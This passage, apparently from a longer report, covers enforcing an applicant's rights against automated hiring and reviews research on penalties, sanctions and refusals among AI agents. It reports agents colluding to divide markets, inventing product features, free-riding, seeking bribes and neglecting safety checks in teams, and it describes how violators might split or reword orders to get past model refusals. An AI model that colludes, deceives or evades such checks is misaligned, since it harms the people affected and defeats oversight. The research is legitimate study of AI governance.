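Anyone with reason to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain, but this does not guarantee a decision on their case. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains that the authority takes complaints into account in its market surveillance. For some systems, the national authority must ask the EU's AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Any fines the AI Office collects go to the EU budget, not to the person harmed.

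The right to an explanation is more personal. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the employer would have to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if the decision isn't solely automated. The employer might arguably satisfy the wording by saying "Your combined score was below our threshold", which would hide the double counting. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would require the employer to disclose how it combined the scores.

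She probably could not use this right today. Article 86 already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. If the vendor puts its system on the market before that date, the amended Act will apply to it only once the vendor significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

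Article 77 could help her most with evidence. An equality body that suspects discrimination against carers can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and that authority must obtain them from the provider or the employer where necessary, without undue delay. The power covers only documents that companies create or keep under the Act, and many of the duties to keep them also start in December 2027. Until then, the equality body would have to rely on whatever powers national law gives it to demand the vendor's scores directly.

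## Setting penalties that make violations unprofitable

Suppose the tribunal rules for the applicant and the employer reviews her application. Whether the next applicant gets a review without bringing a case depends largely on how much skipping it would cost the employer. If skipping reviews and occasionally losing a case costs less than doing the reviews, a profit-seeking employer will keep skipping them, and so will an AI agent instructed to cut costs.

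### The deterrence condition

Pierucci and colleagues write the requirement as an inequality, which in plain terms is:

chance of a sanction × loss from the sanction ≥ gain from the violation

For firms that collude, the gain is the extra profit per round from colluding instead of competing, and the loss includes fines and the sales a firm misses while suspended. The agent only has to respond to profit and loss, even if it doesn't care about the rule.

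Suppose a proper review takes $200 of a recruiter's time and one in ten skipped reviews leads to a sanction. The sanction then has to cost the employer at least $2,000.

| Situation | Chance of a sanction | Loss if sanctioned | Expected loss | Profit from skipping a $200 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | $0 |
| Detection halves | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $100 |
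| Detection halves and the penalty doubles | 5% | $4,000 | $200 | $0 |
| The employer has only $500 to lose | 10% | $500 | $50 | $150 |

In the last row, raising the official penalty changes nothing because nobody can collect more than $500. Regulators do face limits on what they can collect. For example, the retailer Filson's privacy fine was reduced because the company couldn't pay a larger one.

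A rich principal, such as a large employer, can pay a $2,000 fine without noticing, but that doesn't matter as long as the expected loss exceeds the gain from the violation. A fixed fine fails when the gain is larger than the rule-makers assumed. If an honest review would mean reopening a senior appointment at a cost of $10,000, an employer facing an expected loss of $200 still comes out ahead by skipping the review.

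Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, made this calculation for a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. But victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. The expected loss was therefore about 69 points when a signed record proved every genuine report, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses, so intimidation was profitable in both cases. On these figures, agents would have had to report 38% of intimidations to make them unprofitable with certain proof, and 78% with witnesses.

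### Penalties that hit the innocent

Raising the penalty is an imperfect substitute for better detection because innocent parties sometimes pay it too. An employer that does every review may still lose a case because it can't find the record. If that happens 4% of the time, skipping a review raises the risk of a sanction by only 6 percentage points, from 4% to 10%, and the penalty needed to make skipping unprofitable rises from $2,000 to about $3,300. An employer that does every review then faces an expected loss of about $133 per applicant.

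Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for sellers on a platform that can't check their products. In their simulated market, language models write the product listings and often invent features. The platform sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. A flat penalty for each complaint cost honest sellers 9% of their sales. When Yang and colleagues penalized only complaint rates above about 7.5%, slightly higher than the rate honest sellers attracted, honest sellers lost nothing.

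Their penalty also rises with the seller's rating. Buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. To compensate, the penalty takes 4.6 times as much reputation from a top-rated seller as from a bottom-rated one for the same excess of complaints. That multiple depends on an assumption about how quickly scrutiny falls as ratings rise, and a real platform would have to measure that rate through audits.

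Ignoring a low complaint rate makes sense when setting penalties, but not when deciding claims. A buyer misled by a seller with a complaint rate of only 3% is still owed a refund.

### A public ladder of penalties

The governance graph is a way to fix penalties in advance and apply them automatically. It is a public file that lists the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another. The version that Pierucci and colleagues built for markets has five standings:

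| Standing | What it costs the firm | How the firm can leave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Nothing | A suspected violation leads to a warning |
| Warning | Nothing | The warning expires, or continued violations lead to fines |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum | A clean record or a compliance credit restores it, or continued violations lead to suspension |
| Suspended | All sales for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
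| Credited | Nothing | It soon returns to Active, or to a warning if the problem recurs |

After each round, a detector written in ordinary code, with no language model, compares the firms' outputs and market shares with fixed thresholds and opens a case if they look like collusion. A policy program uses the case and the firm's current standing to request a change in standing, such as from Warning to Fined. A separate program, the controller, checks that the public file allows the change and that any waiting period has passed. If so, it changes the firm's standing, deducts the fine, and adds the evidence and the decision to a permanent log. Before the next round, each firm receives a notice of its own standing, the other firm's standing, and what it can do to recover.

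Pierucci and colleagues write the rules in the six-part grammar, so each "or else" corresponds to a move in the graph. The controller can impose only penalties listed in the file. Each log entry includes a hash of the rules in force, so an auditor can check a fine against the version that applied at the time.

A fined firm gains little by starting to comply if it can't reduce its fine. In this graph, a firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of healthier market shares, and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. A firm can hold at most three credits, and they lose value over time, so it can't save up enough to offset a long period of collusion.

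Starting with a warning limits the damage when the detector is wrong. It also keeps heavier penalties available to deter larger violations, since a firm that has already lost everything over a small one has no reason to avoid them.

Issuing a warning before any penalty leaves the first violation unpunished. A firm could collude until it receives a warning, compete until the warning expires, and then collude again. Pierucci and colleagues list cycles like this among the loopholes that need testing. Under a norm, a few unpunished violations may be tolerable if the average level stays low. But if applicants have a right to a review, the first applicant whose review an employer skips is still entitled to it, and warning the employer doesn't provide it.

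### Two firms and two goods

In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues tested the graph in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI firms chose quantities of two goods each round. They could not message each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes on their plans. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models tend to divide such a market, with each firm taking over one good and leaving the other to its rival.

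The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, ungoverned regime, firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt prohibited collusion and market division but set no penalty. In the third, the governance graph applied. Three configurations matched a model against itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired different models. Each of the six configurations ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

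The collusion scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines two measurements, concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good. It is 0.5 if two firms split the sales equally and 0.82 if one firm has 90% of them. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the goods. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts and about 0.88 for one that makes 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The score depends on how far either measurement exceeds its competitive level, the level at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

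| Level | Specialisation or concentration above the competitive level | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, none | Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1, mild | Any excess | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | Over 25%, or over 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | Over 75%, or over 50% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | Over 150%, or over 80% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

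(Levels 3 and 4 also have lower thresholds for runs in which both measurements are high.)

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs without governance to 40 with the written prohibition and 5 with enforced penalties. The average collusion level was 3.1 without governance, 3.0 with the prohibition and 1.8 with penalties. No run in any regime reached level 0, so the penalties reduced collusion without eliminating it.

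The controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, and it refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. If the firms had understood from the start that collusion wouldn't pay, the controller would rarely have needed to fine them, but it issued almost five fines per run. On average, the first sanction took effect in about round five, so the firms probably learned the rule partly through being penalized.

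### Weaknesses in the result

Two of the detector's four signals, concentration and specialisation, also make up the collusion scale. A firm that spreads its output across both goods to avoid fines therefore automatically gets a better score, whether or not customers pay less. If both firms made equally small amounts of both goods, prices could reach monopoly levels and the run would still score 0. The detector's other two signals might catch this, because they measure whether firms change output together or keep their outputs similar. Combined profits fell by 16%, which suggests that customers gained something, but part of that fall was the fines. The price customers paid would be a better test of whether they gained.

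The firms under the graph also received more help: notices every round that advised them to diversify across the goods and showed how close they were to recovering their standing. Firms with only the written prohibition read the same text each round and never learned whether they were complying. To separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice, someone would need to test the same notices without fines.

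Pierucci and colleagues tried several penalty settings and kept those that reduced severe collusion, then collected new runs with the settings fixed. The new runs help rule out settings that only worked by chance, but the chosen settings may still suit this game better than others. Collusion is also easy to detect in a market with only two firms, since each has only one possible partner.

The statistical evidence is weaker than 90 runs per regime might suggest, because runs with the same models and prompts are not independent. If each configuration counts as one observation, there are only six, and all six improved. Pierucci and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03, the smallest the test can give with six observations. The six configurations also use only three models. The effect is large enough that it is probably real for this game and these models, but it would be unwise to expect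 a ninefold reduction elsewhere.

The failure of the written prohibition is probably the result that generalises least. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that a written rule could work very well without any penalty. An AI planner with a confidential file could pass the job to a specialist in its own organisation or to a more rewarding one outside, but the outside specialist was not allowed to receive the file without approval. With no written rule, the planner broke this restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A short rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed rule explaining that relabelling or summarising the file did not lift the restriction reduced it to zero.

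The deterrence condition helps explain the difference. Abdullah X's planner could earn 9 points by asking for approval and 10 by breaking the rule, so it had only one point to gain from a violation. It could also easily recognise the forbidden act, whereas a firm in the Cournot market might gradually come to divide the market without ever deciding to collude. For the applicant's right, this suggests two simple measures to try before raising fines. The rule should define exactly what a review involves, and the platform should make a proper review quick to arrange.

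### Changing the rules and keeping the models

If penalties and procedures change agents' conduct, changing only the rules should change the results. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested this in 33,924 short games. In each game, three agents with different resources had to contribute enough to reach a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined who was eliminated: the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random, one chosen by vote, or nobody until the end, when all three were eliminated. Chen tested every rule with seven models and kept the rest of the game the same.

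Changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by between 22 and 58 percentage points, depending on the model, but no rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents, and the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. A platform can't assume that a penalty scheme that worked elsewhere will work for its own members, and it should retest its scheme whenever they switch models.

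Chen also found that telling agents who will bear a penalty can make that outcome more likely. When the rules told GPT-5.1 agents that the poorest would be eliminated, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of single-round games. When Chen removed that sentence and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 22%. The agents with more resources had evidently been holding back because the penalty would fall on another agent. Hiding the rule helped much less over three rounds, since the agents inferred it from the first elimination. A marketplace that made its smallest seller cover any shortfall in a compensation fund could lead larger sellers to hold back in the same way.

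Evidence rules also affect deterrence, because they change how often the guilty are caught and the innocent are blamed. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) simulated a mining settlement whose tribunal had to decide why parts of the mine had collapsed. In 107 cases of real sabotage, it blamed an innocent party 44 times. The examiners didn't look closely at a collapse if people already believed that the spot was failing, even when that belief had appeared overnight. Marsden and colleagues then required each warning to keep a record of the belief it had replaced, so that a sudden alarm prompted a closer look. With penalties unchanged, wrongful blame fell to 4 cases and correct findings rose from 35 to 75.

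They also did the reverse, keeping the institution and replacing the simple programmed inhabitants with a language model. The amount of work done changed a great deal, but the institution still never accepted a false claim of finished work or the same work twice. However, none of the replacements tried to get around the checks, so this doesn't show how the institution would cope with a capable cheat.

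The governance graph did only modestly well in a second setting. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, adapted it for a barter market of 18 agents and gradually added up to 16 programmed cheats. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,288 points with the graph and 1,209 with no mechanism. They earned 1,556 with a neutral mediator that could carry out both sides of a trade so that neither side could cheat. Each figure comes from a single run, so the graph's small advantage over no mechanism could be due to chance. The graph did produce the most equal earnings, which matters if the goal is to protect every trader and not just raise the average.

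### Agents that don't respond to penalties

The deterrence condition assumes that a violator notices its losses and changes its behavior. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, one agent committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the main test of deterrence and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one hour of game time later. The main offender's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. The other agents committed 11 crimes when the signed record made proof certain, compared with 28 when it did not, but their prompts also told them that proof was certain. No crimes occurred when the software refused the commands for committing them. All three researchers helped design that software, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

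Agents may respond more to what they read about punishment than to punishment itself. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell steadily as the researchers described harsher consequences to the agents. Yang and colleagues found that losing reputation and sales barely changed how often their seller agents lied. The sellers lied less when, after a fall in their rating, they received a short note telling them to reconsider its cause. When the note stayed in the agents' memory, the rate of invented product features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

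A platform can send a note to somebody else's agent, but it can't make the agent read it. The principal controls the agent's instructions, so the principal should bear the penalty. Reducing an agent's influence achieves very little if it has orders to cause conflict, whereas a fine gives whoever wrote those orders a reason to change them. If no one can reach the principal, preventing violations by design is the better option.

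### Repairing the harm

A penalty can satisfy the deterrence condition without helping the victim. In the Cournot experiment, fines reduced the firms' profits, but customers received none of the money. The "restorative" routes in the graph restore the violator's standing. The market tests in this section therefore concern enforcement of a norm rather than redress for victims. If the employer pays a $2,000 fine to the state, later applicants may be more likely to get their reviews, but the fine doesn't give the applicant who complained her review.

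Ng and Shen tested two ways of paying victims. In one version of their market, an agent could take a cheat to court for a fee of 1 point. A guilty agent paid 5 points, of which the victim received 3, and an agent whose complaint failed paid a further 2. One unit of a needed good was worth 3 points, so a victim who lost one unit and won the case ended up a point short after the fee. Agents rarely used the court, and honest agents earned only 852 points, compared with 1,209 when there was no mechanism. In another version, agents could sign contracts under which a cheat paid the victim 6 points directly. That more than covered the loss of one unit, but many agents saw the penalty clause as a risk and refused to sign, and trade fell by more than three-quarters. Victims evidently need to be able to claim compensation for a low fee, and the compensation scheme must not discourage honest dealing.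 Ng and Shen ran each version only once, however, and lost points are easier to replace than a lost chance at a job.

Repair alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose an employer skips a $200 review for each applicant, and the only consequence is an order to carry it out in one case out of ten. The expected cost of skipping a review is $20, so the employer saves $180 each time on average. A fine of $1,800 on top of each order would remove the profit, but the other nine applicants would still get nothing.

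A better remedy is to make the employer go back through its records after the first proven violation and review everyone it skipped. If it skipped 20 applicants and each had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. The employer would then owe all 20 reviews, and an additional fine of about $28 for each would be enough to make skipping them unprofitable. If each applicant's chance of exposing the employer were only 5%, the chance that at least one would do so would still be 64%. Such an order would help people who never knew they had a claim, without enormous fines. But it works only if the employer kept the records, and for many applicants the review would come too late.

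The governance graph could include this kind of repair. At present, a fined firm recovers its standing when the market looks healthier. An employer could instead recover its standing only after every affected applicant has received a review, and the applicants or a body acting for them, not the employer, would confirm this. An employer suspended from the platform couldn't reopen a job there, so the controller could block new vacancies but let the employer deal with old applications. The employer would then have to repair the harm before it could hire again.

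## Getting agents and institutions to act against a violator

In the governance graph, a program collects each fine automatically, but most enforcers have to decide to act. Suppose the employer ignores an order to review the applicants it skipped. The recruitment platform could suspend it, other job sites could refuse its vacancies, and the regulator could take it to court. But the platform would lose a paying customer, and a court case would take up staff the regulator needs elsewhere. Each enforcer may be unwilling to act unless the others do (a coordination problem), or may hope that another will act instead (enforcement free-riding).

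### Resisting together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models protecting rights against a government as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, a ruler facing two groups of citizens can get away with violating one group's rights unless both groups resist together. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) reports an experiment in which paid participants played a version of this game with numerical payoffs.

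| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler respects everyone's rights and nobody resists | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler violates A's rights and nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| The ruler violates A's rights and only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| The ruler violates A's rights and only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| The ruler violates both groups' rights and nobody resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
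| The ruler violates both groups' rights and only A resists | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

When the ruler violates A's rights, A loses 6 points. The ruler keeps 2 of them, B receives 1 for supporting the ruler, and the other 3 are wasted. A group that resists loses 1 point whether or not it succeeds.

In the first case, a ruler violates both groups' rights. If neither resists, each has 2 points. A group that resists alone drops to 1, but if both resist, each gets 7. A group should therefore resist if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. The threshold is this low only because a group that resists alone loses just 1 point. If it lost 20, it would have to be more than 80% sure that the other group would resist.

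A cleverer ruler violates only A's rights. B now has 9 points and would have 7 after helping to defeat the ruler, so B stays out whatever A does. A can predict this, so it gives in to keep the point it would lose by resisting alone.

If the situation repeats, a selfish B may decide to defend A's rights, but only if B might need the same protection. Suppose the ruler picks a new victim at random each round. B can expect an average of 5.5 points a round if nobody ever resists, and 8 if the ruler respects everyone's rights. B loses 2 points now by helping A, but gains 2.5 in every later round if that makes the ruler stop. If B is sure that A will always be the victim, however, B gets 9 a round by doing nothing.

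Employers on the recruitment platform are in B's position, because they benefit from cheap screening and never expect an algorithm to reject them for a job. The applicant is worse off than A. She can't take business away from the platform, which loses nothing if she resists, so any pressure on it has to come from others.

### A public definition of a violation

Enforcers who are willing to act together also have to agree on when to act. Suppose two job sites would each suspend an employer that skips reviews, but only if at least 80% sure that the other will too, because acting alone would lose them too much business. Each site independently judges whether a two-minute check by a trainee counts as a review, and has a 70% chance of deciding that it doesn't. Both will see a violation in 49% of cases, but neither will ever act, because each is only 70% sure that the other agrees.

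A published ruling can remove nearly all of each site's doubt about whether the other sees a violation, provided that each knows the other has read it. Each site then only has to trust the other to act.

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011), the draft of their 2012 model, describes classification institutions, whose job is to issue such rulings.

A public ruling would also give the job sites some legal protection. Competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that agree not to deal with somebody, and if several platforms' agents suspended the same firm on the same day, the platforms could look like a cartel. Each would have a better defence if it could point to the ruling that triggered its decision.

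None of this gives B a reason to give up its extra point. In Weingast's model, that reason comes from repeated dealings, but Cason and Mui found that repetition alone did fairly little. After the first 20 rounds, rulers who met strangers each time violated somebody's rights in 92.5% of rounds. When the same people stayed together for an uncertain number of rounds, the rate was still 87.9%. One reason is that rulers also used repetition to retaliate: if a beneficiary had resisted, they tended to choose that beneficiary as their next victim.

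Communication helped more. When the two citizens could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, violations fell to 75.3% among strangers and 53.2% in the repeated game. In the repeated game, the citizens defeated the ruler in 7 of 263 cases when only the victim of a one-sided violation promised to resist, and in 91 of 140 when the beneficiary promised as well. The promises weren't binding, so some beneficiaries must have been willing to lose points to stop the ruler.

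This suggests that a statement from a large employer or a rival platform would do far more to enforce the applicant's right than another complaint from an applicant. Hiding who spoke up first would also help. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels each round, so that the ruler couldn't tell which beneficiary had resisted, beneficiaries resisted more often. Because the players had points of their own to lose, the experiment is closer to evidence about rights than most experiments with AI agents are. But the players were people, and the stakes were a few dollars.

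### Leaving the work to somebody else

Even an enforcer that could do the job alone may prefer to wait. Economists study this with the public goods game. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave to AI agents, each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the members share it equally:

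payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × total contributions / number of members

In a group of seven, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. If all seven contribute everything, each finishes the round with 32 tokens. If one agent keeps its tokens and the other six contribute everything, it finishes with about 47.4 and the others with 27.4.

The agents can now punish one another, paying 1 token to take 3 from another agent. The free-rider gains about 15.4 tokens by holding back, so the others must spend 6 tokens to make that unprofitable. If the free-rider then starts to contribute, each of the other six gains about 4.6 tokens a round. A lone punisher needs two rounds to recover the 6 tokens, while the other five get the same benefit without paying, so all six want the free-rider punished but each would prefer that another agent do it.

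In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested punishing those who see a violation and don't punish it, a rule he called a metanorm. In his simulation, a witness lost 2 points for punishing a violator and 9 for being caught letting one off. A witness who expected more than a 22% chance of being caught would therefore do better to punish. The norm survived in Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, but when José Galán and Luis Izquierdo repeated the simulation in 2005, they found that the norm could collapse if they ran it for longer or slightly changed the settings. Whoever punishes a bystander also loses something by doing so, so agents may avoid that as well.

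Human institutions avoid some of this by making enforcement somebody's legal duty. The European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a person can sue a data protection authority that hasn't dealt with her complaint, or told her how it is progressing, within three months. The second kind of metanorm is more useful to the applicant because the person harmed by the enforcer's inaction can challenge it herself, though she would still have to find the money for a lawyer.

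### How AI agents use the power to punish

In each of 15 rounds, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let seven copies of a model choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Their prompts described the rules but gave no goal. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
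| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | Close to 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last five rows are all OpenAI models, and the bottom four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Three of those four free-rode often. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since o3-mini on its medium setting never free-rode. Two of the three worst results also come from a single run each. All these models are nearly two years old or older, so the result is a good reason to test newer ones but weak evidence of how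 they would behave.

Every model also rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence. That may be unfair to Llama, whose groups had no free-riders to punish. But rewards are a weak tool in this game, because a token spent on a reward gives the recipient only one token, while a token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

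The option to punish can even make agents cooperate less. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a ten-round game with groups of four agents, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The option to punish lowered the agents' final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Earlier experiments found that it raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2.

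Part of the difference is that the agents had less room to improve. Without punishment, they still contributed between 8 and 15.6 tokens in the last round, when people had almost stopped contributing. But the agents also punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, those who contributed more received more punishment, sometimes from the first round, before anyone could have had a grudge. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists punishment cascades among the failures to expect in agent societies, but Teo found almost no retaliation. Being punished in one round barely affected whom an agent punished in the next. The targeting pattern changed with the wording of the prompt, and these are small, old models, so the results don't show that AI agents in general punish high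 contributors.

An appointed enforcer seems to do better than a crowd of volunteers, though one of the main results supporting this is weaker than it looks. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one agent in a group of five a manager, who could see each contribution and punish or reward. Groups of Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases when left alone and in 100% under a manager. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and in a separate test without a manager, talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%.

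The mixed groups are a fairer comparison, because they could talk both with and without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen Plus, a model that contributed nothing when left alone. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. But when a group contained both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20. A marketplace could probably rely on peer pressure while violators are rare, but it should have an enforcer in place before they become common. It would also need to guard against bribes, since most of the models sought private deals once the manager's job came with a salary.

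All these games test a norm of contributing to a pool. Nobody in them holds a claim that another agent must satisfy.

### When everyone is responsible

Enforcers may fail to act even when they have nothing to gain by waiting. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five real listeners had each acted independently at the lower rate, the chance that at least one would help would have been 84%, no better than with a single listener.

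Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar among agents. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The software could not do both, so the agents had to choose.

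With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Good behaviour by a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

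Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the transcripts for diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. These differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. That figure may be too high, because the model reading the transcripts had access to the number of cases the software had missed. In the recommender task, the link was clear for only one model.

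Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chat closed part of the gap for some models, but reviews by other agents did little, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and also named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level in the sepsis task, and close to it for all but one model in the recommender task.

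In these tasks, all the agents shared a goal and a workspace, whereas enforcers of the applicant's right have different employers and budgets. The patients were also only records in a dataset, with no way to claim treatment. Still, the lesson probably applies. A rule that "the platform, the vendor and the regulator shall ensure" a review encourages each to do only its own part. It would be better to name one of them as the lead, give it power over the others' records, and let a second enforcer take over if the lead hasn't acted within, say, 30 days. The deadline matters because a lead that does nothing can block everyone else.

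### Enforcement by refusal

Another way to stop a violator is to refuse to help. This takes less coordination, because large violations need many people and can fail if only some of them refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where opponents of a coup had gathered, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In October 1973, the US Attorney General and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the special prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor the same evening.

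AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It points out that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

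In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose more broadly that developers build agents that refuse to break a wide range of laws, whoever gives the order. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when that serves the principal. An AI henchman may lack the fear of prison or the conscience that can restrain a human one. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law place duties directly on agents, without giving them rights or legal personhood, although at present only people and organisations can owe legal duties. They consider law-following especially important for agents that exercise government power.

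Only the broader version could help the applicant, because an employer isn't seizing power when it tells its agent to write that a recruiter "considered all relevant experience" although no recruiter opened the file. A law-following agent would refuse to write this if the statement were unlawful. The employer would then have to make the false statement itself or carry out the review.

Refusal can only partly uphold her right, because it can stop a false statement but can't produce a review. An agent that refuses also might not report the attempt. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude object openly to the people it works for, but for now largely rules out reporting them to outsiders without authorisation, so the regulator wouldn't hear of the attempt. And an agent that follows the law protects people only as well as the law does. If a government abolished the right to a review by statute, the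 agent would send the rejections.

### A million copies, one decision

The most serious objection is that many copies of one model don't provide the independent checks that many people do. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is about 0.003%. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, all deciding alike, and there is a 10% chance that the model refuses such orders, the order has a 90% chance of succeeding, and adding more copies doesn't change that. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

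Correlation also works against a violator who makes a blunt request. If a model reliably refuses, asking another copy doesn't help, whereas Nixon only had to ask a third official after two had refused. But a violator can reword an order or divide it into harmless-looking pieces, and can keep trying. The copy that drafts a list of names may never learn what another copy does with it. Diffusion of responsibility makes this worse, since agents in teams tend to keep to their own part.

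Developers can also test a model on thousands of unlawful orders before anyone relies on it, which no army can do with its officers. This advantage lasts only until someone changes the model. Whoever controls the training can remove the refusals from every copy at once, and anyone who downloads a model can try to remove them too.

Whether using models from several companies helps depends on how many of them must comply for a ruler's order to succeed. If five models each have an independent 50% chance of refusing, an order that needs all five succeeds only 3% of the time. If any one of them is enough, the order succeeds 97% of the time, which is much worse than the 50% for a single model, because a varied market gives the ruler more chances to find a model that will comply.

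Using a variety of models therefore protects people only where a violator can't choose which one to ask. That condition holds when two banks' systems must both approve a payment, or when a court must agree to an arrest, but not when an employer can try different recruitment agents until one complies. At the most important steps, the safest course is still to require a person's consent. A ruler can dismiss officials who refuse to sign, but only one at a time, and those officials can tell others why they were dismissed.

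## Keeping enforcers from being bribed or captured

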